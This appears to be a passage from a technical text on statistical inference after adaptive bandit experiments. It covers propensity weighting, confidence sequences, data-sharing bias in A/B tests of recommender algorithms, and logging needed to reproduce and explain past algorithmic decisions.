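People often want to use logged data for more than updating the policy. A news site's editors may want to know how good their less popular article really was, and a researcher may want to know whether a treatment works. Plain averages can mislead them, because luck affected which data the algorithm collected. If the system recorded its propensities, an analyst can correct for this, although the correction has drawbacks.

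### Inverse propensity weighting

If a policy shows the sports article to one visitor in ten, each showing can stand in for ten visitors, nine of whom saw something else. Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) therefore counts the reward from that showing ten times. Write eₜ(a) for the probability that the policy gives arm a at step t. The score of arm a at that step is

gₜ(a) = rₜ / eₜ(a) if the algorithm pulls a, and 0 otherwise

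The IPW estimate of the arm's mean reward μ(a) is the average score over all T steps, including those at which the algorithm pulled another arm. To see that it is unbiased, take the expected score given the history. The algorithm pulls the arm with probability eₜ(a), and the reward is then μ(a) on average, so

E[gₜ(a) | history] = eₜ(a) · μ(a) / eₜ(a) + (1 − eₜ(a)) · 0 = μ(a)

Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) divides each reward by the probability of choosing that arm, which cancels out the effect of earlier results on the choice. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, point out that the estimate's denominator also matters. IPW divides the weighted sum by the number of rounds, T, which is fixed in advance, whereas a plain average divides by the number of times the arm was pulled, which depends on the rewards it happened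 to give earlier.

With the same weighting, police in the predictive policing example could keep all their records. Each crime that officers discover would count as about 1.1 (1/0.9) in the district with 90 per cent of the patrols and as 10 (1/0.1) in the district with 10 per cent.

### The price in variance

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one run. Suppose arms 1 and 2 each pay 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. After one pull of each, the algorithm gives the leader a probability of 0.9, or tosses a fair coin if the arms are tied. The third pull then gives arm 1 these scores:

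| After two pulls | Chance | Propensity of arm 1 | Possible scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 leads | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 or 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Tied | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 or 2 | 0.5 |
| Arm 1 trails | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0 or 10 | 0.5 |

The average is correct in every row. For the variance, the expected square of the score is 0.5 · E[1/e], because the reward is 1 half the time. Here

E[1/e] = ¼ · (1/0.9) + ½ · 2 + ¼ · 10 ≈ 3.78

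so the variance is 0.5 · 3.78 − 0.5² ≈ 1.64. If a fair coin always decided the third pull, the variance would be 0.5 · 2 − 0.5² = 0.75. Most of the increase comes from the runs in which arm 1 trails. Its score is then 0 in 19 cases out of 20 and 10 in the remaining one.

A larger experiment shrinks the errors, but they still don't follow the normal distribution that standard confidence intervals assume. Hadad and colleagues simulated trials with a million participants and two identical arms. A fair coin assigned the first half of participants, and the arm that was ahead then got 90 per cent of the second half. Arm 1's second-half scores scatter three times as widely if it was behind halfway through as they do if it was ahead. The IPW estimate is therefore precise in some trials and imprecise in others, which gives its distribution heavier tails than a normal curve. This probably explains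 why weighting removed most of the bias in the Thompson sampling simulations by Williams and colleagues but left the false-positive rate at 11 per cent.

### Propensities of zero

The proof that IPW is unbiased requires dividing by the propensity, so it fails if the propensity is zero. Under UCB1, the propensity is zero for every arm except the one the algorithm pulls. In the earlier example with a million visitors, UCB1 shows the sports article about 11,000 times and gets about 1,100 clicks. Each click counts once, because the article's propensity was 1 whenever the site showed it. The IPW estimate is about 1,100 / 1,000,000, or 0.11 per cent, although the true click rate is 10 per cent. Wang and colleagues note that the standard weighting methods don't apply to deterministic rules like UCB1.

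One workaround is to estimate the propensity from how often the algorithm pulled the arm in the past and set a minimum value for it. According to Hadad and colleagues, this does not guarantee normally distributed errors. For UCB1, an analyst can still use the plain average of the 11,000 showings, which will be close to 10 per cent. But if a policy never shows sports to readers in a certain city, neither a plain nor a weighted average of the logged data can estimate their response to it.

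### Doubly robust estimates

An analyst can reduce the variance by starting from a prediction and using the weighted reward only to correct it. If m is a prediction of the arm's mean reward, made from earlier data only, the new score is

gₜ(a) = m + (rₜ − m) / eₜ(a) if the algorithm pulls a, and m otherwise

The correction averages μ(a) − m, so the score still averages μ(a), even if the prediction m is poor. In the three-pull example with m = 0.5, when arm 1 is trailing, its score is 0.5 nine times out of ten and either 5.5 or −4.5 otherwise. The variance over all runs falls from 1.64 to 0.94.

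Statisticians call this augmented inverse propensity weighting. It is also called a doubly robust estimate because, in general, either the propensities or the prediction must be correct, but not both. In an experiment run by an algorithm, the propensities can come from the log, so a bad prediction makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Even a perfect prediction leaves some variance, since the correction still multiplies the noise in the reward by up to ten. If the propensity is zero, the score is just the prediction, so the estimate depends entirely on the model's accuracy.

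### Adaptive weights

The analyst can also weight the scores unequally. In the three-pull example, arm 1's first pull had a propensity of 1, so its score has a variance of only 0.25. Averaging it equally with the IPW score from the third pull raises the variance to 0.47, so discarding the third pull would be better than weighting the two scores equally.

Hadad and colleagues instead give each score a weight hₜ that depends on the propensity:

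estimate = Σ hₜ · gₜ(a) / Σ hₜ, for example with hₜ = √eₜ(a)

If the prediction m is accurate, the variance of a score is about σ²/eₜ(a), where σ² is the variance of a single reward. Multiplying the score by √eₜ(a) multiplies its variance by eₜ(a), which leaves σ². Every step then adds about the same variance, so the total no longer depends on how much the algorithm happened to favour the arm, and in long experiments the error, measured in standard errors, follows a normal distribution.

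The options compare as follows in the three-pull example, where the true mean is 0.5. The weighted estimates leave out the second pull, which always goes to arm 2.

| Estimate of arm 1's mean | Average over all runs | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| First pull only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| IPW scores, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| IPW scores, weights √e | 0.469 | 0.245 |
| Plain average of arm 1's pulls | 0.45 | 0.185 |

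The square-root weights bring back a small bias because their sum is random. Hadad and colleagues prove that this bias disappears in long experiments if the propensities shrink slowly enough to stay above some constant times t^(−α), with α less than 1. To meet this condition, the algorithm has to pull inferior arms more often than UCB1 would, so its regret grows at least in proportion to T^(1−α), which is slower than T but faster than ln T.

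They tested the method on three arms with up to 100,000 decisions, using Thompson sampling with a minimum propensity of t^(−0.7)/3. The intervals from adaptive weights had roughly the right coverage, even when the worst arm got only about 50 pulls. Standard intervals around plain averages contained the true value far too rarely when the arms were equal or nearly equal. But the plain average often had the smaller total error, as it does in the table, especially when the arms differed clearly. The better choice therefore depends on whether the analyst needs a single estimate or a reliable interval.

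Square-root weights are the simplest choice but don't give the most precise estimates. Hadad and colleagues divide the total variance among the steps, letting the analyst decide at each step how much of the remainder to assign. For an arm that looks inferior, their preferred scheme assigns more of the variance to early steps, because later pulls of that arm will be rare and their scores very noisy. This gave narrower intervals than square-root weights in their simulations.

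### Weighted regression

Analysts often want to know more than an arm's mean reward. A health researcher may ask whether prompts work better in the evening, and an advertiser may care about later spending when the algorithm learned only from clicks. Analysts usually answer such questions with a regression, which chooses the parameters θ that best fit the data. Least squares and logistic regression are M-estimators, which maximise a sum of terms that each measure how well θ fits one observation.

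Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, multiply each term by

Wₜ = √( π₀(aₜ | xₜ) / eₜ(aₜ) )

where π₀ is a policy that the analyst fixes in advance, such as a fair coin. The variance of the estimate involves the square of the weight, and Wₜ² converts the algorithm's propensities into those of π₀. The key part of the variance is then the same as if π₀ had collected the data. An observation with propensity 0.1 counts three times as much as one with propensity 0.9, whereas under IPW it would count nine times as much.

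In simulations, Thompson sampling chose between two actions that were equally good in every context, with the probability of choosing each action kept between 0.05 and 0.95. Without the weights, 90 per cent confidence regions contained the true parameters much less than 90 per cent of the time, even with more data. With the weights, coverage was reliable.

The proof requires a stationary environment, propensities that stay above a fixed minimum and a model of the right form. The later work on replicable bandits, described in the section on repeated trials, allows the model to be wrong but restricts the algorithm. The weights also don't carry over to reinforcement learning, because the analyst would have to know the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which Zhang, Janson and Murphy do not expect in practice.

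### When ordinary intervals suffice

For stable arms, such as those under UCB1, the analyst can use the plain average with an ordinary confidence interval, without needing propensities. For tied arms under Thompson sampling, Han's wider intervals are an alternative if the analyst knows how many arms tie.

The plain average can have normal errors even when the arms are not stable. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, consider an algorithm that first chooses between two equal arms by tossing a fair coin. It then picks the arm that led after this phase with a fixed high probability until the end. Each arm's share of the pulls depends on which arm led, so neither arm is stable. If the coin phase is a tiny part of a long experiment, the plain average still has normal errors, because the few results that decided the leader hardly affect it. The IPW estimate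 does not have normal errors even then. If the coin phase lasts for half the experiment, the plain average does not have normal errors either.

It is hard to know whether a particular experiment is long enough. Hadad and colleagues observe that an epsilon-greedy algorithm stabilizes only after it has found the best arm, and how long that takes depends on gaps between arms that nobody knows beforehand. Experimenters tend to use adaptive methods when participants are scarce, so they seldom collect much data after that point. With UCB1, the bias of tied arms fades so slowly that one-sided tests remain distorted in any realistic experiment.

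### Intervals valid at any stopping time

The methods so far also assume that the experiment ends at a fixed time. In practice, people look at the results every day and stop when they like what they see. A confidence sequence allows this. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … such that

P( the true value lies outside Cₙ for at least one n ) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the intervals have a 95 per cent chance of all containing the true value, so the analyst can stop at any time and use the current one.

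Bibaut and Kallus explain that the results of an arm's first pull, second pull and so on are ordinary independent draws, and the algorithm decides only how many of them the analyst sees. An interval that is valid for every number of pulls at once is therefore also valid for the number the algorithm chose. This holds for UCB1 too, and it doesn't require propensities.

For rewards between 0 and 1, a simple confidence sequence follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which also supplies UCB1's bonus. Allow the interval after n pulls to fail with probability α / (n(n + 1)). These probabilities add up to α over all n. The interval then extends on each side of the average by

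√( ln(2n(n + 1)/α) / (2n) )

After 1,000 pulls with α = 0.05, the confidence sequence extends 0.094 on either side of the estimate. An ordinary 95 per cent interval for an arm with a mean of 0.5 extends only 0.031, and the confidence sequence takes almost twelve times as many pulls to become that narrow. Researchers have found much tighter constructions, but in simulations by Hadad and colleagues even these often gave wide intervals that contained the true value more often than intended. The analyst must also know a limit on the rewards or on their variance. A 97.5 per cent sequence for each arm is enough to compare two arms at the 95 per cent level.

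Approximate confidence sequences do not require the known limit, but they give up validity early in the experiment, when the approximation is poor. Bibaut and Kallus point out that a confidence sequence is no wider than necessary if the experimenter stops exactly when it first excludes zero. This stopping rule is the worst case the sequence protects against, so the result needs no further correction.

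### Simulating the algorithm

If rewards are 0 or 1, an analyst with a working copy of the algorithm can build a confidence set by simulation instead of relying on theory, a procedure that goes back to Wei and colleagues in 1990. The analyst picks a possible pair of true means, say 0.5 and 0.6, simulates the algorithm thousands of times with those means, and checks whether the real experiment's result would be unusual among the simulated ones. The pairs for which it would not be unusual form the confidence set. The method works for any algorithm and stopping rule, but the number of combinations to simulate grows exponentially with the number of arms. A grid of 100 values per arm has 10,000 combinations for two arms and ten billion for five.

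Simulation can also give a more powerful test than weighting. Bibaut and Kallus report a comparison by Hirano and Porter for Thompson sampling that updates once, halfway through the experiment. A test based on the plain difference between the averages, with a cut-off from simulation, detected real effects more often than a test that used weights to obtain a normal distribution, and nearly as often as any test could.

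### No standard method yet

Bibaut and Kallus conclude that inference after adaptive experiments is "certainly not a solved problem yet". *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 36 studies from health research, found no convergence on a single correction. Of these studies, 23 accounted for the adaptive design in the final analysis, 12 relied on properties of the design itself, and one used a conventional analysis.

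The studies also tested some properties much more often than others. Where the measure was relevant, 26 of 32 studies reported the power of a test (its chance of detecting a real effect), but only 8 of 35 measured the bias of the estimate and 5 of 12 measured the coverage of the intervals. A method with a good false-positive rate may therefore still estimate the size of an effect poorly, and most of these studies would not have revealed it.

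The effect of adaptive assignment on statistical power also varies widely. Song and colleagues cite a simulated trial with 116 participants in which the Gittins index, a rule that maximises discounted reward, gave 87.9 per cent of participants the better treatment. Its power was 23.7 per cent, compared with 90 per cent under equal assignment. In another simulation, with 600 participants, a milder design gave 58.4 per cent the better treatment. This design, combined with an analysis that used the participants' characteristics, raised power from 74.2 to 85.0 per cent. A designer who plans the assignment and the analysis together can evidently avoid much of the loss of power, at least if the assignment is not too lopsided.

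### From single arms to whole policies

With the propensities in the log, an analyst can also estimate how well a different policy would have done. If the new policy π would have taken the logged action with probability π(aₜ | xₜ), its estimated average reward is

(1/T) · Σ rₜ · π(aₜ | xₜ) / eₜ(aₜ)

If the algorithm showed sports when its probability of doing so was 0.1, and the new policy would have shown sports with probability 0.3, that observation counts three times. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) extends this weighting to policies learned from the experiment itself. It gives confidence intervals for how much such a policy improves on a baseline, which are valid in long experiments.

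The formula works for a policy that stays fixed or changes only in ways the analyst can specify for the logged data. A new learning algorithm would have made different choices, received different data and so learned a different policy. Companies that want to compare two learning algorithms therefore usually run both on live users.

### Two algorithms that train on each other's data

In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to version A or version B to estimate the difference between giving everyone A and giving everyone B. The estimate is correct only if a user's result doesn't depend on which version other users got. Two learning algorithms break this condition when both train on the data of all users, as they commonly do on large platforms. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting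 error symbiosis bias.

A simplified version of their model shows how large it can be. Suppose an exploring algorithm gets 9 clicks per 100 visits and a more cautious one gets 10, before any gain from training data. Training either algorithm on a full set of the exploring algorithm's data adds 4 clicks per 100 visits, training it on a full set of the cautious algorithm's data adds 1, and training it on a mixture adds something in between. The company assigns half of its users to each algorithm.

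| | Explorer | Cautious algorithm | Cautious minus explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves everyone (the truth) | 13 | 11 | −2 |
| Test with shared data | 11.5 | 12.5 | +1 |
| Test with separate data | 11 | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| Test with separate clusters of users | 12.7 | 11.3 | −1.4 |

With shared data, both algorithms gain 2.5 clicks from the mixture, but only the explorer loses clicks by exploring, so the worse algorithm scores higher in the test. With separate data, each algorithm has half as much to learn from and gains half as much, so the test understates the difference between them. In the last row, the company assigns whole groups of similar users to one algorithm, and 20 per cent of what an algorithm learns about a user comes from outside that user's group. This result is the closest to the truth, but it would be less accurate if the groups overlapped more.

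### A field experiment with countries

Brennan and colleagues looked for this kind of spillover on a recommender system with millions of users. The company had randomly assigned whole countries to either the old algorithm or a new one that promoted recently published content. Data from both groups of countries went into the same training set. If this caused spillover, the old algorithm should also have begun to recommend more recent content, especially in countries whose users had similar tastes to users in treated countries.

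The results fit this prediction. Engagement with recent content rose more in control countries whose users had engaged with more of the same content as users in treated countries before the experiment. Among treated countries, such overlap made almost no difference, probably because the new algorithm already got plenty of data on recent content from its own users. Because the control group had partly received the treatment, comparing the two groups would understate how much the new algorithm raised engagement with recent content.

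The experiment randomized which countries got the new algorithm, but not which countries had similar tastes. Countries that share content with many others may also share a language or follow the same events, so their results could have moved together even without spillover. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous evidence on how well grouping by country reduces the bias. The pattern makes spillover likely but does not give a reliable estimate of its size.

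### When the test picks the wrong winner

A company can often tolerate an error in the estimated size of the difference between two algorithms, as long as the estimate still identifies the better one. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, therefore ask when the bias reverses the sign of the estimated difference. In their model, two users arrive at each step, one for each algorithm, and both results go into a shared history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, their distributions stay the same over time, and a single arm is best.

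One example is a test that compares the greedy rule with UCB1. For arms with reward probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, at least 29 per cent of greedy runs settle on the worse arm, as calculated earlier. On its own, the greedy rule therefore loses an average of at least 29,000 rewards per million decisions, while UCB1 loses fewer than 300. But if the two share data, the greedy rule's expected regret stays below a fixed number no matter how long the test runs, while UCB1's still grows like ln T. The greedy rule then looks better in a long enough test, but a company that adopted it for all users would lose the UCB1 exploration that had made it work.

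The proof relies on UCB1 pulling the best arm often enough that the arm's average in the common history stays close to its true mean. The greedy rule can then choose a worse arm only while that arm's average is too high, and each pull tends to bring the average down. The expected number of such mistakes stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs. The same result holds for any partner algorithm that reliably pulls the best arm more than about (4/Δ²) · ln T times, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm's mean and another arm's. This includes versions of epsilon-greedy whose ε shrinks over time.

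Sharing data does not reverse the ranking of two algorithms if the worse one is worse because it explores too much. Li, Wang and Wang prove this for versions of UCB1 and epsilon-greedy with adjustable exploration, whose regret grows like T^α when they run alone. If two of them share data, the one with the larger α still has the larger regret, because it keeps exploring even when the other's data make this unnecessary. In simulations, sharing also preserved the ranking of two copies of Thompson sampling that differed only in the accuracy of their starting assumptions.

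These results concern averages over many tests, but a company usually runs only one. Sharing data can make a single test more likely to pick the better algorithm. In simulations with two versions of UCB1, the better version won more often when they shared data than when each ran alone, perhaps because both then faced the same lucky or unlucky results. With the two copies of Thompson sampling, the better copy won less often when they shared data, probably because the data helped the copy with the worse assumptions catch up.

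### The ramp-up check

Before a test, nobody knows whether the new algorithm explores too little. Li, Wang and Wang propose checking for this while raising the new algorithm's share of users in stages, as many companies already do. If the algorithm that looks better really is better, the average result over all users should rise as its share grows. If the average falls instead, that algorithm may depend on the other's exploration.

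In the example with clicks, let p be the cautious algorithm's share of users. Both algorithms gain 4 − 3p clicks from the common data, so the overall average is

(1 − p) · 9 + p · 10 + (4 − 3p) = 13 − 2p

The cautious algorithm appears to be ahead by one click at every stage, but the overall average falls as its share grows, from 12.8 clicks at 10 per cent to 12 at 50 per cent and 11.2 at 90 per cent.

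For the greedy rule and UCB1, the theory guarantees only that the overall average will decline at some point before the greedy rule has all the users. UCB1 may explore enough even with a small share of users, so the decline could come very late. The theory also assumes that each stage starts with an empty history. On a live platform, the greedy rule could keep benefiting from data that UCB1 collected in earlier stages, which would delay the decline further. Because the stages run one after another, a holiday or a slow news week can also lower the overall average. A decline is still a reason to investigate before launch, but seeing none in the early stages is weak reassurance.

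### The drawbacks of separating the data

Training each algorithm only on its own users' data removes the spillover, but each algorithm then learns from less data than it would have after launch. A new algorithm that gets 5 per cent of users may lose the test simply because it had less data. Brennan and colleagues describe a partial solution, which is to compare two groups of equal size and leave all other users out of the comparison. The two algorithms then have equal amounts of data, but one that needs more data than the other is still at a disadvantage.

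Keeping each group's data separate also takes more computing and storage. In Li, Wang and Wang's example, a social network ranks posts by their predicted number of likes. For each group, the company would have to count likes separately and train and store a separate set of neural networks. Large platforms run many tests at once, which multiplies the computing and storage they need.

Some companies divide the content as well as the users, so each group sees only its own half of the items. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues with 100 users and 1,000 items, ordinary tests could exaggerate how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. Dividing both users and content removed more of this bias than the other designs under the standard settings. But an algorithm may perform differently when it can choose from only half the items. Assigning similar users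 as a group removed the least bias and gave less precise estimates, though it did not overcorrect, as the other designs could.

A company can also switch all users back and forth between the two algorithms. Only one algorithm runs at a time, but its effects can continue after the switch. For example, a shopper may see a product under one algorithm and buy it under the other. Demand may also change between periods for unrelated reasons. If the algorithms share a history, each learns from data the other collected.

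Another approach keeps the shared data but changes how each algorithm trains on it. A method by Si, which Brennan and colleagues describe, gives an observation less weight if the algorithm being trained would have been unlikely to collect it. The greedy rule would then gain little from UCB1's exploration. The method depends on probabilities, as inverse propensity weighting does, so the platform has to estimate how likely each algorithm was to make every recommendation. This is hard in a large system with many interacting parts.

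## Reconstructing a past decision and finding why it changed

Suppose the news site showed sports to a reader on Monday and politics to a reader with seemingly the same record on Wednesday. The learner state, the random draw, the environment, the record or the computation may have differed. To find out which, an engineer has to recompute both decisions, and a list of who saw what and who clicked isn't enough to do that.

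### What the log has to hold

The algorithm drew each action from π( · | xₜ, sₜ₋₁), so to reproduce a decision, an engineer needs the context xₜ, the learner state sₜ₋₁ and the random draw. To check the learner state, the engineer also needs the earlier data in the order the learner processed them.

| Item in the log | Why an engineer needs it |
|---|---|
| Context at the moment of the decision, including the available actions | Another program may have updated the reader's profile since |
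| Action before any override | The propensity belongs to the algorithm's choice, not to an editor's |
| Propensity | It provides a check on the recomputed policy |
| Policy version | It identifies the learner state behind the decision |
| Random seed | It reproduces the draw |
| Order of updates | The same data in a different order can produce a different model |
| Waiting time for rewards | It determines which clicks the learner had counted |

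The order of updates matters for a model that adjusts its weights after each event, because the size of each adjustment usually depends on the current weights. If the learner state consists only of counts, the order makes no difference.

The waiting time matters because it determines when the learner counts a missing click as a failure. MSN waited ten minutes. If a reader clicked after eleven minutes, the click would appear in the site's traffic records, but the learner would already have counted that showing as a failure. An engineer who retrained the model from the traffic records would therefore get a different model.

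The system also has to wait the same length of time after every action before passing the result to the learner. Agarwal and colleagues simulated a system that passed on clicks on the two most popular articles sooner than other clicks. The trained policy's estimated performance on the training data was 1.3 times its performance on test data. The ratio was 1.7 when the learner gave new data a constant influence.

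A log can also mix information from before and after the decision. Some systems accidentally store the chosen action among the context features, so the learner trains on information that doesn't exist when it has to choose. In the same experiments, this mistake inflated the estimate by a factor of 8.7, more than any other error tested.

### How the Decision Service repeats its decisions

Agarwal and colleagues designed the Decision Service, the Microsoft system that chose articles for MSN, so that engineers could repeat an online run offline. One part of the code computes a probability for each action, and another makes all the random draws. The seed for each draw combines the event's key with an identifier for the application, so that two applications using the same key don't make correlated draws.

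The service stores each model under its own identifier and logs that identifier with every decision. It also records the order in which the learner processed events, because messages between machines can arrive out of order. Finally, it records changes to the learning process, such as MSN's daily reset of the learning rate, which controls how strongly a new event changes the model.

These records helped the team find out why one MSN model performed badly. They reproduced the run and ruled out the service's own components. The fault was a bug in Vowpal Wabbit, the learning software. The model had started from an earlier one whose training data covered too narrow a range, which triggered the bug and reset the limits on the model's predictions to values that did not fit the actual rewards of −1 and 0. In other cases, the team could identify the problem, such as missing data, from the point where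 the offline run first differed from the online one alone.

The team had not tested full reproducibility with a learner spread over several machines, because a single processor core had been enough for all their live deployments.

Microsoft announced the service in July 2016 and released a public preview of a successor, Custom Decision Service, in May 2017, according to Microsoft's *Multiworld Testing*. Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* reports that this preview became Azure Personalizer. Customers have been unable to create new Personalizer resources since 20 September 2023, and Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation* lists 1 October 2026 as its retirement date.

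### Rerunning two conflicting decisions

The policy gave politics a probability of 0.7 on Monday and 0.9 on Wednesday. For each reader, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and shows politics if the number is below that day's probability. Monday's number was 0.82, so the reader saw sports. Wednesday's was 0.35, so the reader saw politics.

The engineer starts by rerunning each decision with its archived policy, context and seed. If the result doesn't match the log, either the record is wrong or the computation doesn't repeat exactly, and she has to find out which before attributing the change to the learner. She should compare the propensity as well as the action. With only two articles, a faulty record will often produce the logged article by chance, but a wrong profile or model would usually change the propensity. If the propensity matches and the action doesn't, the seed may be wrong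 or an editor may have overridden the choice. UCB1's propensity is always 1, so she has to compare the arms' scores instead.

If both reruns match, she repeats Monday's decision with 1,000 new seeds and the same policy. About 300 should lead to sports. Two readers with this record who arrived on Monday would have seen different articles 42 per cent of the time, so luck alone could explain the difference.

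She then runs the later policy on Monday's context, with each of the two original draws:

| | Monday's draw (0.82) | Wednesday's draw (0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's policy (politics 0.7) | Sports | Politics |
| Wednesday's policy (politics 0.9) | Politics | Politics |

Either change alone was enough to switch the choice from sports to politics, so neither the new policy nor the new draw is the only cause. If Wednesday's policy had given politics a probability of 0.8, Monday's draw would still have led to sports, so the switch would have required a different draw.

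If the site offered different articles on the two days, the engineer also has to swap the lists of available articles. These reruns recompute only the algorithm's choice, so they cannot show why one reader clicked and another did not.

### When the computation does not repeat

If a large neural network scores the actions, the rounding effects described earlier can make an exact rerun fail, so the log should also include the batch size, the number format and the type of processor. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that rounding changed the chosen action only when the top scores were nearly tied. If the two best options in a failed rerun have clearly different scores, the cause is more likely an error in the record than rounding.

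A company that uses another company's language model over the internet usually can't control the hardware or the batch size, but it can store the model's answers. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, software that does this for agents, programs in which a language model takes a series of actions. It saves each answer under a hash, a short code computed from the whole request. On a rerun, a request with the same hash gets the saved answer without a new call to the model. In strict mode, the software compares the rerun with the log event by event and reports the first difference. Nakajima's demonstration produces 671 events from 103 model calls, and two runs give identical logs because all the answers come from storage.

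A successful rerun of this kind confirms that the program around the model produces the same results again, but it doesn't show how often the model would have answered the same request differently.

Stored answers also make it cheaper to test a change. An engineer can alter a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, reuse the saved answers for the first 149 steps, and pay for new model calls only from step 150 on. But the new answers can vary by chance, so to isolate the effect of the setting, she would have to continue the run several times with the change and several times without it.

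### If one earlier event had been different

When the reruns point to a change in the learner state, the engineer may want to know which event caused it. For example, she may discover that a bot made one of the clicks on sports and ask what the policy would be now if the learner had not learned from that click.

Rege distinguishes two ways to answer this. In replay, the changed learner processes the old log, and all later data stay the same. In recollection, the history stays the same up to and including the event, but the changed learner then acts again and collects new data. Since these data could turn out in many ways, the result is an average over the possible futures.

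Under the greedy rule, replay and recollection can give very different answers. Suppose arm A failed on its only trial, B succeeded, and the algorithm then pulled B 1,000 times. If replay removes A's failure, the learner still processes the same 1,000 pulls of B and ends with no data on A. With recollection, the learner tries A again, because the rule gives every arm one trial. If A succeeds this time, the algorithm may choose it often.

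For a small change in how strongly the learner weights an event, Rege proves that

effect under recollection = average effect under replay + Σ (change in a future's probability) × (final result of that future)

where the sum runs over all possible futures. In ordinary supervised learning, the probabilities do not change, so the sum is zero.

### An example with opposite signs

Rege also proves that replay and recollection can disagree about whether an event raised or lowered the final result. In the example, a learner makes two pulls. Its learner state is p, the probability of choosing arm 1, and after a reward r it makes the update

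ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + η · r/p after pulling arm 1

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − η · r/(1 − p) after pulling arm 2

Here η is the learning rate. The update divides the reward by the propensity, so a reward for an unlikely choice changes the policy more.

The learner starts with p = 1/4, pulls arm 1 and gets a reward of 1. With η = 0.27, this raises p to 1/2. For the second pull, let η be 1.5, let arm 1 always pay 1, and let arm 2 pay 1 in 95 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise. The final value of p then depends on the second result and on whether the learner used the first reward:

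| Second result | Probability in the original run | Final p with the first update | Final p without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 50% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Arm 2 pays | 47.5% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Arm 2 fails | 2.5% | 50% | 25% |

Replay keeps the probabilities in the second column. Removing the first update then raises the final p from 51.1 to 52.3 per cent on average, as if the first reward for arm 1 had made the learner less likely to choose it. This happens because the second reward for arm 1 counts for more if the learner is still unlikely to choose arm 1.

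With recollection, the learner without the first update has only a 25 per cent chance of pulling arm 1 the second time. The probabilities of the three results become 25, 71.25 and 3.75 per cent, and the average final p falls to 28.8 per cent. The first reward therefore made the learner more likely to choose arm 1, mainly because it led to another pull of that arm.

Such reversals require large updates. If the learning rate is small and the propensities stay away from 0 and 1, Rege proves that the gap between the two effects is at most of order η². The effect of a single event is typically of order η, so replay is then a good approximation. A compromise is to let the changed learner influence the data for only the next few steps and then return to the original probabilities. Rege bounds the resulting error.

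### When the log is enough for recollection

It is sometimes possible to calculate the effect under recollection without collecting new data. The analyst passes the changed learner through the old log and gives each logged future the weight

product over all later steps of (changed learner's probability of the logged action) / (logged propensity)

In the example, the weight is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 if the second pull was of arm 1, and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 if it was of arm 2. The weighted average of the last column is

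0.5 · 0.5 · 99.3 + 1.5 · (0.475 · 4.3 + 0.025 · 25) ≈ 28.8 per cent

which is the same as under recollection.

Rege proves that this works if the learner influences later data only through its actions. Later contexts may depend on earlier actions, as they do in reinforcement learning, provided the log contains those actions. The analyst must also know the update rule, be able to evaluate the final policy, and have data from a policy that gave a nonzero probability to every action the changed learner might take. UCB1 usually fails the last condition because it makes no random draws.

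The method fails if the environment responds directly to the learner state, as when a lender publishes its scoring rule and applicants adapt to it before they apply. Rege's proof uses environments that produce the same data under the actual learner state but respond differently to any other state. Their logs have the same distribution, so an analyst could not use them to tell which environment is real. Even knowing the result of replay for every possible future would not distinguish them.

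Long logs also cause a practical problem. The result is an average over many possible runs, but a live site has usually recorded only one. The weights also multiply at every step. Suppose removing an event changes the probabilities of two arms from 50 per cent each to 52 and 48 per cent at every later step. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is about 5 after 1,000 steps and nearly 9 million after 10,000, at which point almost all the information would come from a tiny fraction of runs. The weights are less extreme if the event's effect fades.

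### Testing a new algorithm on an old log

Engineers also use old logs to estimate how a different learning algorithm would have performed. In the simplest method, the log comes from a system that chose actions uniformly at random. The new algorithm receives each logged context and picks an action. If its choice matches the logged action, it receives the logged reward and learns from it. Otherwise, the test discards the record. Researchers call this replay too, but it is closer to Rege's recollection because the new algorithm's choices determine which records it learns from.

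With K actions, only about one record in K matches, so an algorithm gets only about 2,000 chances to learn from a log of 20,000 records with ten possible actions. Nicol, Mary and Preux call this time acceleration in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014). A simple algorithm that learns fast can therefore beat one that learns more slowly but would have been ahead after 20,000 decisions.

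More data would solve this problem in a stationary environment, but not on a news site where articles come and go. If the site offers 20 articles at a time, the tested algorithm gets as many chances to learn during an article's two days online as it would in 2.4 hours of live traffic. A longer log adds new articles but doesn't give the algorithm more time on each one. Nicol and colleagues suspect this is why an algorithm that ignored context won a contest on Yahoo news data.

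Their remedy is to draw K times as many records as the log contains, with repetition, so that the number of matching records is about the size of the original log. They also add a little random noise to the contexts to keep the algorithm from memorising repeated records. The larger sample restores the number of learning steps but contains no new readers.

### Agents that decide from stored records

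Many language-model agents store the results of earlier attempts and read them before they act. This memory is then the learner state, even if the model's weights never change. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) alters one aspect of the memory at a time and tests whether the agent's next decision changes. It swaps the scores of different actions, moves intact pairs of actions and scores to other positions, or renames the actions in both the memory and the list of options.

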